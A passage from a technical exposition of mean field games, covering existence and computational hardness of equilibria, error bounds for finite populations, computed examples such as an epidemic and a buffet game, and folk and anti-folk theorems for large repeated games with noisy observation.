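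This argument fails when actions tie, because the generated path is then no longer unique. Saldi and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over the shares of the population that are in state x and take action u, instead of over policies. Any mixture of optimal choices is optimal, so the set of answers to each guess is convex. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to procedures with more than one answer, then implies that an equilibrium exists. Their theorem covers infinite horizons with discounting and a wide range of state spaces, if costs and transitions are continuous and do not grow too fast.

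The same idea extends to a random mean field if policies may depend on the history of the major player's states and actions. With finitely many states, actions and periods, there are finitely many histories, and under a given π each history fixes one value of μ. From a guess of the probabilities with which the government and a resident in each state will act after each history, one can compute μ after every history and the expected reward of every action if everyone follows the guess from then on. One can then replace the guess with any probabilities that use only the best actions. If rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in μ, Kakutani's theorem gives a guess that needs no replacement because it already uses only the best actions. Nobody can then gain by changing one action after any history, and because the game has a last period, nobody can gain by changing several. This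 holds for the government too, since the calculation includes the effect of its actions on μ.

So an equilibrium always exists for finite models like the epidemic with a government, once residents can remember past seasons and decrees. But in that equilibrium, residents might behave differently after two histories that led to the same season and the same infected share. A policy that takes only (x, x⁰, μ) as input can't do that, so the argument doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists among such policies. Cui and colleagues note that existence might be easier to prove for policies that ignore μ, but dynamic programming doesn't produce those, because the best action depends on the whole state.

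In the cheaper-protection game, with the price at 0.28 and a low season, the equilibria depend on the infected share at date 0. Below about 0.492 the only equilibrium is that nobody protects, and above about 0.508 the only one is that all the healthy do. In between there are three. Any rule that selects one equilibrium for each μ₀ must therefore jump somewhere in that interval, and the expected cost of being healthy jumps with it.

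The model could start at an earlier date, with residents' choices determining μ₀. If many protect, μ₀ lands just below the jump, where the future is worse for the healthy and protecting was hardly worthwhile. If few protect, μ₀ lands just above it, where the future is better for the healthy and protecting would have been worthwhile. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, and a mixture of choices that put μ₀ exactly at the jump would be one only if the cost there happened to leave people indifferent. A public coin toss at the jump would restore equilibrium because it can give the expected cost any value between those on either side. A weak equilibrium allows this kind of extra shared randomness.

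Restrictions on the game can rule out such jumps. The uniqueness result of Höfer and colleagues for short games also covers their master equation, which has no common noise. For longer horizons, they point to the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. In continuous time with common noise, *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2014) proves existence and uniqueness under a weak monotonicity condition. It does so first for a short duration, then extends the solution step by step to any finite duration.

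Economists met the same difficulty in models where households save against their own bad luck while booms and recessions affect everyone. Cao proves in *Recursive Equilibrium in Krusell and Smith (1998)* that such an economy has an equilibrium whose state includes more than the distribution of wealth, for example the households' value function. The extra variable records which of several possible futures people expect, so two histories with the same distribution can continue differently. If there is never more than one possible future, the distribution and the aggregate shock are enough. Bergin and Bernhardt extended anonymous sequential games to aggregate uncertainty in 1989. In 1995 they proved that equilibria exist in these games with a general state space for the uncertainty, and that equilibria have Markov representations when the economy is stationary and the aggregate shocks follow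 a Markov process.

### How hard is it to find one?

A proof using Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but does not give a fast way to find one. There may be no fast way in general, because Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate mean field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if the game has only two periods and the population's distribution affects rewards but not transitions.

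PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a huge collection of one-way paths, described by a short program that gives the points before and after any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, with a table of payoffs for each player, is also PPAD-complete.

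One of their proofs encodes any two-player game, with a row player and a column player, as a mean field game. Half the population starts in a "row" state and half in a "column" state. In the first period each person chooses one of their side's strategies and moves to a state that represents it. In the second period each person receives the average payoff of that strategy against the strategies the other half chose. The shares of the row population in its different states then correspond to the row player's probabilities, and likewise for the columns. Nobody gains by changing strategy if and only if the two sets of shares form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for such mean field games would therefore solve all two-player games fast.

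The rewards in this construction are linear in μ, about as simple as they could be. In the hardness result for linear rewards, the required accuracy is part of the input, so the result does not rule out a method that is fast when a rough answer is enough. For a somewhat richer class of rewards, built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, Yardim and colleagues prove hardness even when the allowed error is fixed except for shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of states.

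Given the path of μ, one backward pass through the periods solves the MDP, and given π, one forward pass computes the path of μ. The hard part is finding a policy that is optimal for the path it generates. In infinite-horizon games that require a stationary distribution, even finding a distribution that a given policy leaves unchanged is hard. Yardim and colleagues show that this problem is PPAD-complete when transitions may depend on μ.

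Their model has no common noise, which is the special case in which the season never changes, so games with a random mean field are at least as hard. These results concern the worst case. Earlier work had already found efficient methods for finite-horizon games in which transitions do not depend on μ and the rewards satisfy a monotonicity condition. The two-decision epidemic took only a few lines of arithmetic because each resident's best choice at date 0 did not depend on what the others did.

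## How good the reduction is in a finite population, and what it assumes

The representative player's policy is optimal against the mean field, but the distribution in a finite population fluctuates around the mean field, so one of N players might gain by abandoning that policy. Cui and colleagues bound this gain for games with a major player. They assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are Lipschitz, and that all permitted policies are Lipschitz with a common constant. If (π, π⁰) is an equilibrium of the limit game, then the same policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game with N minor players, with ε of order 1/√N. The guarantee also covers the major player, and it allows the mean field to be random.

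"Of order 1/√N" means that ε is at most C/√N for some C that does not depend on N, so multiplying the number of players by 100 divides the bound by 10. But C depends on the horizon, the number of states and the Lipschitz constants, and it can be very large.

### How errors pass from one period to the next

The proof compares expected values in two systems. In the finite game, the tagged player uses π̂ and all the other minor players use π. In the limit, the representative player uses π̂ against the mean field that π generates. The proof does not compare paths because the two systems need not share any randomness.

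Let f be any Lipschitz function of the tagged player's state and action, the major player's state and action, and the distribution. The claim for period t is that the expected value of f differs between the two systems by at most a constant times 1/√N, with the same constant for every permitted π̂, π and π⁰.

In period 0 this follows from the law of large numbers, because the starting states are independent draws from μ₀. The step from period t to period t + 1 has three parts:

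1. Replace the actual distribution μᴺₜ₊₁ with the prediction Tₜ^π(x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μᴺₜ), the distribution one would expect if all the minor players used π. Cui and colleagues bound the average gap between them by |X| × (2/√N + (1 + |U|)/N), where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and actions. The 2/√N comes from the players' individual luck. The remainder comes from the deviator and is only of order 1/N.
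2. Let the major player and the deviator read the prediction instead of the actual distribution when they choose their next actions. Their policies are Lipschitz, so their action probabilities change by at most a multiple of the same gap.
3. Average f over all the randomness between the two periods. This leaves a function g of the five quantities in period t. It is the same function in both systems and it is Lipschitz, so the claim for period t applies to it.

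The claim has to cover every Lipschitz function, not only the rewards, because each step back one period replaces f with a different function g. In this proof, the Lipschitz constant of g is at least |X|²|U| times that of f. That factor is 8 for the epidemic's two states and two actions, so over 300 periods the constant grows by a factor of at least 8³⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹. Much of this growth comes from loose inequalities. For example, if neither the transitions nor the policies respond to the distribution, a gap between two distributions can't widen from one period to the next, yet the proof still allows for an eightfold increase.

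### From payoffs to incentives

Each period's reward is a Lipschitz function of the five quantities. Adding up T periods therefore gives a payoff error e, of order 1/√N, such that

|J_N(π̂) − J(π̂)| ≤ e for every permitted π̂,

where J_N(π̂) is the tagged player's expected total reward in the finite game and J(π̂) is the representative player's in the limit. The gain from deviating is then

J_N(π̂) − J_N(π) = [J_N(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J_N(π)] ≤ e + 0 + e = 2e.

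The middle bracket cannot be positive because π is optimal in the limit. If π is only approximately optimal there, so that a deviator could gain up to δ, the total becomes 2e + δ. This case applies to policies computed numerically.

The same e must work for every deviation π̂, because the most profitable one may change with N. If the error vanished only for each fixed π̂ separately, then for every N some other policy could still do well. For the major player, the same chain of inequalities applies to J⁰. The major player's deviations move the mean field, but they do so in both systems, and the claim holds for every permitted π⁰.

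The factor of 2 is often larger than necessary, because the two payoff errors tend to have the same sign and partly cancel. But an error of order 1/√N can occur, as a small change to the two-decision epidemic shows. Suppose that at date 1, in a high season, the expected infected share is exactly 37.5%. Protection lowers the payoff by 0.3, and the risk of going without it lowers the expected payoff by the same amount (0.8 × 0.375), so always protecting is optimal in the limit. In a city of 100, the actual share has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. A healthy resident who observes the actual share and skips protection when it is below 37.5% gains about 0.8 × 0.045 × 0.4 = 0.014 on average. In a city of 10,000, the standard deviation and the gain are both ten times smaller.

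### What each assumption does

Individual luck can matter more when there are more states. If the expected shares are p(x), the average gap between actual and expected shares is at most Σₓ √(p(x)(1 − p(x))/N), which is never more than √((|X| − 1)/N). With two states and 10,000 players, the gap is at most 0.01. With ten states, the same bound requires 90,000 players. If a resident's state includes their house number, there are at least as many states as residents, and the bound is too large to be useful. This is another reason types help only when there are few of them.

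Continuous states are harder still. Yardim and colleagues list a 2013 result by René Carmona and François Delarue for players who move through d-dimensional space, where the error is of order N^(−1/(d+4)). Ignoring constants, the error for a million players is about 0.06 in one dimension and 0.25 in six.

When transitions are Lipschitz, a small sampling error stays small. Suppose instead that an unprotected resident's infection risk is 4% when more than 20% of the city is infected and zero otherwise, and that each resident starts out infected with probability 20%. In the infinite-population limit, the infected share is exactly 20% and nobody catches the disease. In a finite city, however large, the share starts above 20% almost half the time, and then 3.2% of the residents catch it in the first period.

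Rewards matter only in the last step, which uses the closeness of the distributions to show that the payoffs are close. This step can fail if the reward jumps at a threshold. Suppose a government pays a bonus to everyone who took precautions, provided the infected share is at most 20%. If the share in the limit is exactly 20%, the bonus is guaranteed in the limit, but in a real city the government pays it only about half the time. The limit would then misstate the players' incentives, even though it still predicts their states well.

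The proof uses independence of the starting states only at time 0. If a coin toss shifts everybody's starting odds together, the modeller can treat the coin as common noise and include its result in the major player's state. The proof uses independence of the players' moves, given the present states and actions, in every period. If residents live in households of four who always fall ill and recover together, a city of N people has the scatter of a city of N/4 independent residents, which is twice the scatter it would have if all N were independent.

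The condition on policies is the most restrictive, and it applies to the deviator, the other minor players and the major player.

The deviator's policy does not need to be Lipschitz. Let V be the value function of the representative player's MDP, and let the deviator in the finite game use any policy, including one that depends on other players' names and histories. If the next distribution always matched the prediction of Tₜ^π, the Bellman equation would imply that the deviator's reward today plus the expected V tomorrow is at most V today. The actual distribution differs from the prediction by an amount of order 1/√N. V is Lipschitz in μ if the transitions, the rewards, π and π⁰ are, so the inequality fails by at most an amount of the same order in each period. Over T periods, these errors add up to at most order 1/√N, so no deviation earns more than V at the start plus a term of that order.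 This argument does need π to be optimal in the limit among all policies, not only among the Lipschitz ones.

For everyone else the condition is a problem, because when a player chooses from a finite list of actions, the best one usually stays the same over a range of distributions and then switches abruptly. This happens at the infection threshold in the epidemic equilibrium of Cui and colleagues. In their buffet game, described below, players stay where they are until the other table has enough extra food to justify the walk.

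One could replace the jump with a ramp, so that the probability of taking precautions rises evenly over a short interval. Residents near the threshold are almost indifferent, so each loses little by randomising. But a steep ramp has a large Lipschitz constant K, and halving the width of the one-point ramp considered earlier raises K from about 4 to about 8. A narrower ramp tends to reduce δ and increase e.

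Without common noise, the difficulty disappears because a policy need not take μ as an input. For example, "take precautions until period 288" does not jump as μ changes. Yardim and colleagues use policies of this type, which depend only on the date and the player's own state, without needing a continuity condition.

The same approach works with a major player if policies depend on the history of the major player's states and actions instead of on μ. The earlier argument from Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such policies for finite models like the epidemic. Nobody in the finite game then reacts to sampling error in μᴺ, so μᴺ differs from the mean field determined by that history only by the accumulated sampling error, which is of order 1/√N if the transitions are Lipschitz. The epidemic with a government therefore has an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε of order 1/√N, in which all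 residents use the same policy, although the number of histories makes such a policy impractical.

Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed horizon because its proof uses induction over every period. For games that never end but discount future rewards, Cui and colleagues cut the game off once the remaining rewards are negligible and apply the theorem to the earlier periods. This proves that the gain from deviating goes to zero, but not how fast, because a smaller target for ε needs a later cut-off date and C grows with the horizon.

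### How many players a given accuracy takes

Yardim and colleagues make the dependence on the horizon explicit. Their game has no major player, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let L again be the Lipschitz constant of the step from one period's distribution to the next. They show that, when everyone uses the same policy, the average gap between the empirical distribution and the mean field in period t is at most

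(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ) × 1.25 |X| / √N.

Each period adds a new sampling error of at most 1.25 |X|/√N, and moving to the next period multiplies the earlier errors by at most L. A player who deviates adds only a term of order 1/N.

With two states, the number of players needed to guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 after ten periods, which means that each share is off by at most five percentage points on average, is:

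| L | Error multiplied by | Players needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 11 | 76,000 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 18 million |
| 2 | 2,047 | 2.6 billion |

A gap in the distribution affects a deviator's payoff in two ways. It changes the rewards directly, and it changes the odds of the deviator's own moves, so the probabilities of being in each state drift away from their limiting values by an amount that builds up over time. Adding both effects over all periods, Yardim and colleagues arrive at the sampling term already met in the bound for approximately symmetric games. The gain from deviating is at most of order

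T²(1 − Lᵀ) / ((1 − L)√N), or T³/√N when L = 1.

If L is below 1, this grows only with the square of the horizon. If L is above 1, it grows exponentially.

If no player's transitions depend on the distribution, the players who follow π move independently. Sampling errors then don't accumulate, and the payoff error is only of order T/√N.

The paper's general formula for L adds the influences of the distribution, the player's own state and the player's own action on the next state. For the epidemic in a permanent high season without forced precautions, L = 0.2 + 0.98 + 0.2 = 1.38, which is above 1, and 1.38³⁰⁰ is about 10⁴². Like the earlier bound on one player's influence, this bound is therefore uninformative over 300 periods, though the actual errors may be far smaller.

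### A game in which sampling error takes over

Yardim and colleagues also prove that an exponential dependence on T is unavoidable in general. Their counterexample is the six-state game mentioned earlier, in which a small imbalance between left and right keeps growing. In even periods, every player is on the left or on the right and chooses A or B. The choice changes nothing except that the player moves to one of four states that record it: left-A, left-B, right-A or right-B. In odd periods the players collect rewards, and then each of them, whichever side they were on, goes left with probability

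1/2 + 8 × (left share − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1, and right otherwise.

The reward for choosing A is the size of the player's own side divided by the size of the larger side. The reward for choosing B is the size of the other side divided by the size of the larger side. Small extra rewards break ties and favour the less popular choice.

In the limit, exactly half the population starts on each side, and the split stays even. A and B then give the same payoff, and the tie-breaking rewards leave only one equilibrium, in which everyone chooses A or B with equal probability.

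With 10,000 players, the share on the left at the start has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If that share is 50.5%, each player then goes left with probability 54%, so about 54% are on the left at the next choice. The probability then rises to 82%, and one round later everybody is on the left. With a million players, a typical start is 50.05%, and the share goes through about 50.4%, 53.2% and 75.6% before reaching 100%, so having a hundred times as many players delays the collapse by one round.

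Once everyone is on the same side, choosing A gives a reward of almost 1 and choosing B almost 0. A player who tosses a coin averages about a half per round, while one who always picks A averages nearly 1. Since a round takes two periods, the gain from deviating is close to T/4 in a long game. Yardim and colleagues prove that for every T and N, either N is at least of order 2ᵀ or the gain is at least of order T. For T = 40, ignoring constants, the mean field prediction would need about a trillion players to be accurate.

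This is consistent with the theorem of Cui and colleagues, which applies to this game. For a fixed T, the gain falls to zero in proportion to 1/√N, but only once N is huge, so C must be exponential in T.

Part of the problem is that the policy does not depend on the population's actual distribution. The players' choices do not affect which side they go to, so a player needs to know only the current shares and does not have to forecast later ones. A good policy chooses A on the larger side and B on the smaller one, with some mixing near an even split because of the tie-breaking rewards. If everyone used a policy that responds to the current shares in this way, a deviator could gain only an amount of order T/√N, which arises because players do not know exactly how many others will choose A. This better equilibrium also exists in the limit, but the definition of a mean field equilibrium admits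 the coin-tossing policy too, because it requires optimality only along the path on which the population stays exactly balanced.

### Games without a last period

For infinite-horizon games with discount factor γ, Yardim and colleagues study stationary equilibria, where the policy and the mean field stay constant over time. If one period's update never moves two distributions further apart, sampling errors add up over time rather than multiply, and the gain from deviating is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). Even in this favourable case, the bound can be weak. With γ = 0.9 and a million players, it is of order 1, while the largest possible total reward is 10.

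Without that condition, the rate itself can be worse than 1/√N. For each γ between 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1, a variant of the left-right game has a unique stationary equilibrium from which a deviator gains at least of order

N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

The exponent depends on how fast the imbalance grows and how heavily future rewards are discounted. The imbalance starts at about 1/√N and at least doubles every two periods, so it becomes large after about log₂ N periods. A reward that far in the future is discounted by the factor γ^(log₂ N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)). Over two periods, the product of growth and discounting is 2γ², which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/√2. In that case, the late periods, when the population has collapsed onto one side, account for most of the gain.

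For γ = 0.9 and N = one million, log₂ N is about 20 and 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12, compared with 0.001 for the familiar 1/√N. Reducing 0.12 to 0.01 would take about 14 trillion players, again ignoring constants, while 1/√N reaches 0.01 with 10,000. As γ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the gain does not vanish for any finite population.

### Three computed games

We can't tell from the worst cases how well the method works on ordinary examples. Cui and colleagues tested it on the epidemic and two other games, all with a major player and two possible states for each minor player.

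In the buffet game, guests at a conference choose between two tables, and a caterer refills one table at a time. Each table has a food level from 0 to 4. A guest who sets out for the other table arrives with probability 0.14 per period, and a table loses food with probability 0.2 times the share of guests standing at it. Guests like food (0.75 per level) and dislike crowds (0.5 times the share of guests at their table) and walking (1 per attempt). The caterer wants both tables to be full and their food levels to be equal. All the guests start at the same table, and the game lasts 100 periods.

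In the advertising game, two companies sell subscriptions and a regulator sets the price of advertising. The companies follow a fixed rule, so the players are the regulator and the consumers. The regulator wants to avoid a monopoly. The consumers prefer the more popular product and decide how open to be to switching.

Cui and colleagues rounded the distribution to a grid with 120 steps, which made both the representative player's MDP and the major player's MDP finite, and looked for equilibria in two ways. One was repeated best response, which replaces the current policies with optimal responses to them in every round. It usually ran into the cycles mentioned earlier, and its exploitability kept oscillating.

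Fictitious play also computes a best response in every round, but it responds to the average of past policies and then adds the result to the average:

new average = n/(n + 1) × old average + 1/(n + 1) × best response.

Each round therefore changes the population's behaviour less than the one before. Exploitability fell with this method in all three games, for both the minor and the major player, and the outcome did not depend on the starting policies.

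Cui and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of fictitious play, which averages continuously, reduces total exploitability at the rate 1/τ, where τ is the running time. The proof assumes, among other things, that transitions do not depend on the distribution and that minor players prefer less crowded states. The epidemic violates the first condition, since infection depends on the infected share, and the advertising game violates the second. Progress was smoothest in the buffet game, which they say satisfies most of the conditions, though its food levels do depend on where the guests are. Fictitious play therefore worked in games that the theorem does not cover, but the evidence comes from only three games.

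To test accuracy in finite populations, they simulated the N-player games with the learned policies and compared the players' average total reward, averaged over 1,000 runs (5,000 for the buffet), with the mean field prediction. As N grew, the averages quickly approached the prediction, leaving a small error that they attribute to the grid and the finite number of players. The learned policies violate the Lipschitz condition because their values jump from one grid cell to the next. A policy that chooses actions uniformly at random satisfies the condition and gave similar results.

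These simulations measure J_N(π) − J(π), the payoff error when everybody follows π. They do not measure how much a deviator could gain in the finite game, because the exploitability that Cui and colleagues report is for the rounded limit. Computing that gain directly looks feasible, at least for the epidemic. With 100 other residents, the tagged player's exact problem has only 404 states, since the season doubles the 202 counted earlier, and one could solve it by working backwards from the last period.

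The computed behaviour is at least plausible. In the epidemic, infections rise towards the end of the game, when an infection has less time to do harm. The government forces precautions mainly in low seasons, because in high seasons the risk is enough to make people careful on their own.

### Guarantees for every player

An ε-Nash equilibrium in the usual sense limits a player's expected gain from deviating, averaged over starting states. A player with an unusual starting state might still gain much more than ε. With finitely many states, the limit on the average also limits the gain from each starting state. If a share p of the population starts in some state and the average gain is at most ε, a player who starts there can gain at most ε/p, because a player's best deviation never has a negative gain. In the epidemic, where 20% start infected, an infected resident can gain at most 5ε. The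 bound is weaker for rarer states, but it is still of order 1/√N.

When a state such as wealth has no upper limit, there is no smallest p and this conversion fails. Djete and Touzi therefore bound the largest gain across all players, given each one's starting state. They do this for a one-period game and for a continuous-time game in which players' choices do not affect the size of the random shocks. The payoff may also depend on the whole probability distribution of a player's final state, not only on an average, so it can include risk aversion directly.

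The stronger guarantee requires a stronger form of continuity. Djete and Touzi can bound every player's gain by the same small amount if the functions that govern the game are Lipschitz in a capped transport distance. Moving a share s of the population by a distance d contributes s × min(d, 1), and the distance between two distributions is the smallest total over all ways of rearranging one into the other. Because of the cap, one player among a thousand can change the distribution by at most 0.001, however far that player moves.

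Many natural models are not Lipschitz in the capped distance. If one of a thousand traders becomes richer by a million, average wealth rises by a thousand, but the capped distance between the old and new wealth distributions is at most 0.001. A model in which traders respond to average wealth therefore fails the condition, although it can be Lipschitz in the more common distance, which counts the full distance moved. For models that are Lipschitz only in this weaker sense, the uniform bound of Djete and Touzi covers players whose starting state lies within n^δ of the origin, where n is the number of players and δ is a positive constant. This region grows with n and eventually contains almost all players, but the bound does not cover the most extreme ones.

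## Cases in which a single player does matter

The accuracy theorem of Cui and colleagues assumes that small changes in the distribution cause small changes in behaviour. This assumption can fail when the same players interact repeatedly, because they can all watch for a single player's deviation and respond to it. One player then matters in a population of any size.

### A threat that works at any population size

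Suppose N players decide in every period whether to contribute 1 to a common fund. Every player, contributor or not, receives 3 times the fraction of players who contribute. The game never ends, and players discount the future by a factor γ per period. Each player gets 3 − 1 = 2 per period if everybody contributes and 0 if nobody does. A contribution raises the contributor's own return by only 3/N, which is less than its cost of 1 when N > 3.

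Now let everybody follow the rule "contribute until anyone fails to, then never again", which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy. Each player collects 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ). A player who stops contributing gets 3 − 3/N once and nothing afterwards. Stopping does not pay if

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 − 3/N,

which holds for every N once γ is at least 1/3. The threat is also credible, because after a failure nobody gains by being the only one to contribute.

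This equilibrium does not exist in the limit. The representative player's choice does not change the contributing share, so the others keep contributing whatever this player does, and not contributing yields 3 per period instead of 2. Not contributing also yields 1 more per period for any other path of the share, so the only mean field equilibrium is that nobody contributes. This is an equilibrium of the finite game too, consistent with the theorem, but the finite game also has the equilibrium that gives everyone 2 per period.

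The trigger strategy is a policy of the familiar form π(u | x, μ). Let a player's state record whether they contributed last round, let μ be the share who did, and start the game at μ = 1. The policy is to contribute if μ = 1 and not otherwise. It needs no further memory, because once one player fails to contribute, nobody contributes from the next round on. But when μ falls from 1 to 1 − 1/N, every player's probability of contributing falls from 1 to 0, so the policy's Lipschitz constant is at least N. The theorem requires one Lipschitz constant for all N, so it excludes the trigger strategy.

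The punishment for defecting need not be immediate. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) studies a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time where players revise their choices one at a time, at random moments. Each player's running cost is 1 if everybody cooperates and 2 if everybody defects, and a lone defector among cooperators has a cost of 0. If players cooperate only while everyone does, a defection spreads gradually as the others get their turns to revise. This strategy is still an equilibrium for large N if the discount rate is below 1, but in the infinite-population limit the only equilibrium is universal defection.

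The objection also applies to finite games, though the threat needs a different form. In the finite-horizon version of that dilemma, nobody cooperates in the last period, so the threat has no force in the period before, and so on back to the first. Doncel and colleagues restore it by adding a third action, "punish". If all defect, each has a cost of 2, and if all punish, each has a cost of 3. In either case, nobody gains by switching alone. Three rounds are then enough for the threat to work. Everybody cooperates in round one at a cost of 1, then defects twice, for a total of 5. If anyone defects in round one, everybody punishes twice, and the defector's total is 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. In the limit, nobody would notice the early defection, and the defector's total would be 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

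Threats of this kind are the basis of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for each of them than what they could secure alone. For example, players can defect for k rounds and then cooperate, returning to defection if anyone deviates, and each k gives a different equilibrium. Doncel and colleagues show that none of these remains an equilibrium in the infinite-population limit. In their repeated game, the payoff per round is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. Each player therefore averages 1 + γᵏ under this rule, but a player who keeps defecting unnoticed averages 1 + 2γᵏ.

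*A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* (Yoon, 1999) shows that anonymity alone does not protect a deviator. The players in Yoon's game see exactly which actions the group took, but not who took them. After a deviation, everyone knows that it happened, and each player knows whether they were responsible. The other players all take the same punishing action, which they can do without knowing who deviated, and the deviator accepts the punishment because resisting would restart it. The group then returns to cooperation. This works because everyone detects the deviation with certainty.

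### When players make mistakes

Suppose that each player does the opposite of what they intend with probability 0.05, independently in every period, and that everybody sees only the number of contributions. Let γ = 0.9. The original trigger no longer works, because among 100 players somebody accidentally fails to contribute in more than 99% of periods. A workable threat needs a threshold, such as "contribute until the count falls below k, then never again".

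A player who decides not to contribute brings on the punishment only if the other N − 1 players make exactly k − 1 contributions. Even then, the decision changes what the player actually does only with probability 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The deviation therefore raises the chance of punishment by at most

0.9 × (the largest single probability of the others' count).

The count spreads over a range of order √N, so this largest probability is about 0.18 for 100 players and 0.018 for 10,000.

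The loss from punishment is limited. With mistakes, universal contribution is worth 3 × 0.95 − 0.95 = 1.9 per period and universal refusal 0.1. The difference of 1.8 per period, from the next period onward, is worth 1.8 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 16.2 today. By comparison, a player who decides not to contribute gains 0.9 × (1 − 3/N) immediately.

| Players | Immediate gain from not contributing | Largest possible expected loss |
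|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.9 × 0.18 × 16.2 = 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.018 × 16.2 = 0.27 |

With 10,000 players, the threat cannot deter anyone. The bound covers every rule that bases a collective punishment on the count, with or without a threshold, because adding or removing one contribution changes the probability of any set of counts by at most the probability of the most likely count.

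With 100 players, the bound does not rule out the threat, but it is loose because it ignores punishments triggered by mistakes. The best rule here is to stop cooperating after a period with eight or more missing contributions. Even if everyone is loyal, this happens in about 13% of periods, so cooperation is unlikely to last long and a deviator has less to lose. The expected loss from deviating is about 0.70, less than the 0.87 needed to deter it. With 100 players, the threat works if γ is at least about 0.94.

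Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, first published in 1980, showed that firms in a market with many participants are not visible enough to sustain collusion by threats, unless information is extraordinarily precise. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) states a similar requirement using differential privacy, a concept from data protection. If no player's action changes the probability of any signal by much, equilibrium play is close to what it would be if the game were played once.

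### How fast the mistakes may fade

Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, start from the paradox that a game with finitely many players and a game with a continuum of them can have radically different equilibria. They mention that this had drawn attention in the cases of a monopolist selling durable goods, corporate takeovers, and governments tempted to abandon their announced policies. The paradox disappears if players observe one another with noise and the aggregate noise does not fade too rapidly as the population grows.

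The contribution game shows what "too rapidly" means. Suppose the probability of a mistake is 1/N instead of 0.05. Accidental failures then average one per period, whatever the population size, and the others make exactly one with probability 0.37. Under the rule "stop after two or more missing contributions", a player who deviates gains about 1 but expects to lose about 1.96 at γ = 0.9, so the threat deters deviation in arbitrarily large populations. If the probability of a mistake falls more slowly than 1/N, or not at all, the number of accidents grows without limit and eventually makes any one person's choice undetectable.

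The noise in the contributing share vanishes as N grows in all these cases, because the share averages over N players. In the working paper *When are Agents Negligible?*, Pesendorfer and Levine (1992) state the condition that aggregate noise must disappear as the population grows, "but not too rapidly".

Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, put the noise in what players observe. In their model people leave the population at random, and each newcomer makes one irreversible choice after observing a signal about the current distribution of actions. If newcomers observe the distribution exactly, a version of the contribution game has an equilibrium at every large N in which they contribute only when all the others do. The paper instead assumes that the probabilities of the signals are Lipschitz in the distribution. The aggregate response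 is then smooth even when each newcomer's policy jumps, because a small change in the distribution changes the signal probabilities only slightly. Iijima and Oyama prove that in a sufficiently large population nobody ever takes a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Contributions therefore cease, since contributing is dominated by not contributing.

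This puts the Lipschitz condition on information, where a modeller can often justify it, rather than on strategic choices. One example is a newcomer who looks at k randomly chosen people.

A population can need to be very large before a single player's effect is negligible. Suppose newcomers look at ten people and refuse to contribute if they see a single refusal. While refusals are rare, each newcomer refuses with a probability of about ten times the refusing share, so that share grows exponentially at a rate of 10 − 1 = 9 per average lifetime. Starting from one refusal in N, contributions collapse in about ln(N)/9 lifetimes, which is one lifetime for 10,000 people and only two for 100 million. The original deviator may well still be alive to be harmed by the collapse.

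### Patience against numbers

Threats can still work when signals are noisy. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) prove a folk theorem for games with noisy public signals, provided that the signals are rich enough to tell deviations apart. Their result is consistent with Green's because they fix the number of players and let γ approach 1, while Green fixes γ and lets the number of players grow.

The contribution game shows both effects. The table shows how patient players must be for the best threshold rule to sustain full contribution when mistakes have probability 0.05. Patience here is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future periods that matter to a player.

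| Players | Required 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 17 |
| 1,000 | about 75,000 |
| 10,000 | more than 10³⁰ |

Enough patience can deter free-riding in a population of any fixed size, but for any fixed level of patience, some populations are too large. The numbers grow this fast because the threshold must be low enough that accidental punishments are rare compared with the occasions when one person's contribution is decisive. In a large population, this is true only far out in the tail of the distribution, where decisive occasions are extremely rare, so only an enormous punishment can deter free-riding.

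Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove in general that when rewards and punishments fall on everyone together, as in a price war, cooperation is impossible unless 1/(1 − γ) is exponentially large in N.

They also study strategies that single out individuals, where the limit on cooperation depends on how much the players learn. Without mistakes, one bit of public information per period, "everyone cooperated" or "someone did not", sustains cooperation in a group of any size. With independent mistakes, the number of bits needed grows in proportion to N. Let C be the most information that the public signal can carry about what the players did. If (1 − γ)N/C is large, play must be close to what the players would do in a single round. A count of contributions among 10,000 players can take 10,001 values, so it carries at most about 13 bits. With γ = 0.9 the ratio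 is about 75, so little cooperation is possible even with strategies more sophisticated than a threshold.

Random audits are a nearly optimal use of information. If each player's action becomes public with probability C/N, a folk theorem holds provided that (1 − γ)N log N / C tends to zero, so the requirement is sharp up to the factor log N.

### Players who never contribute

Patience does not help, however, when some players always take the same action and nobody knows how many of them there are, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) assume in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. In the contribution game, these would be people who never contribute.

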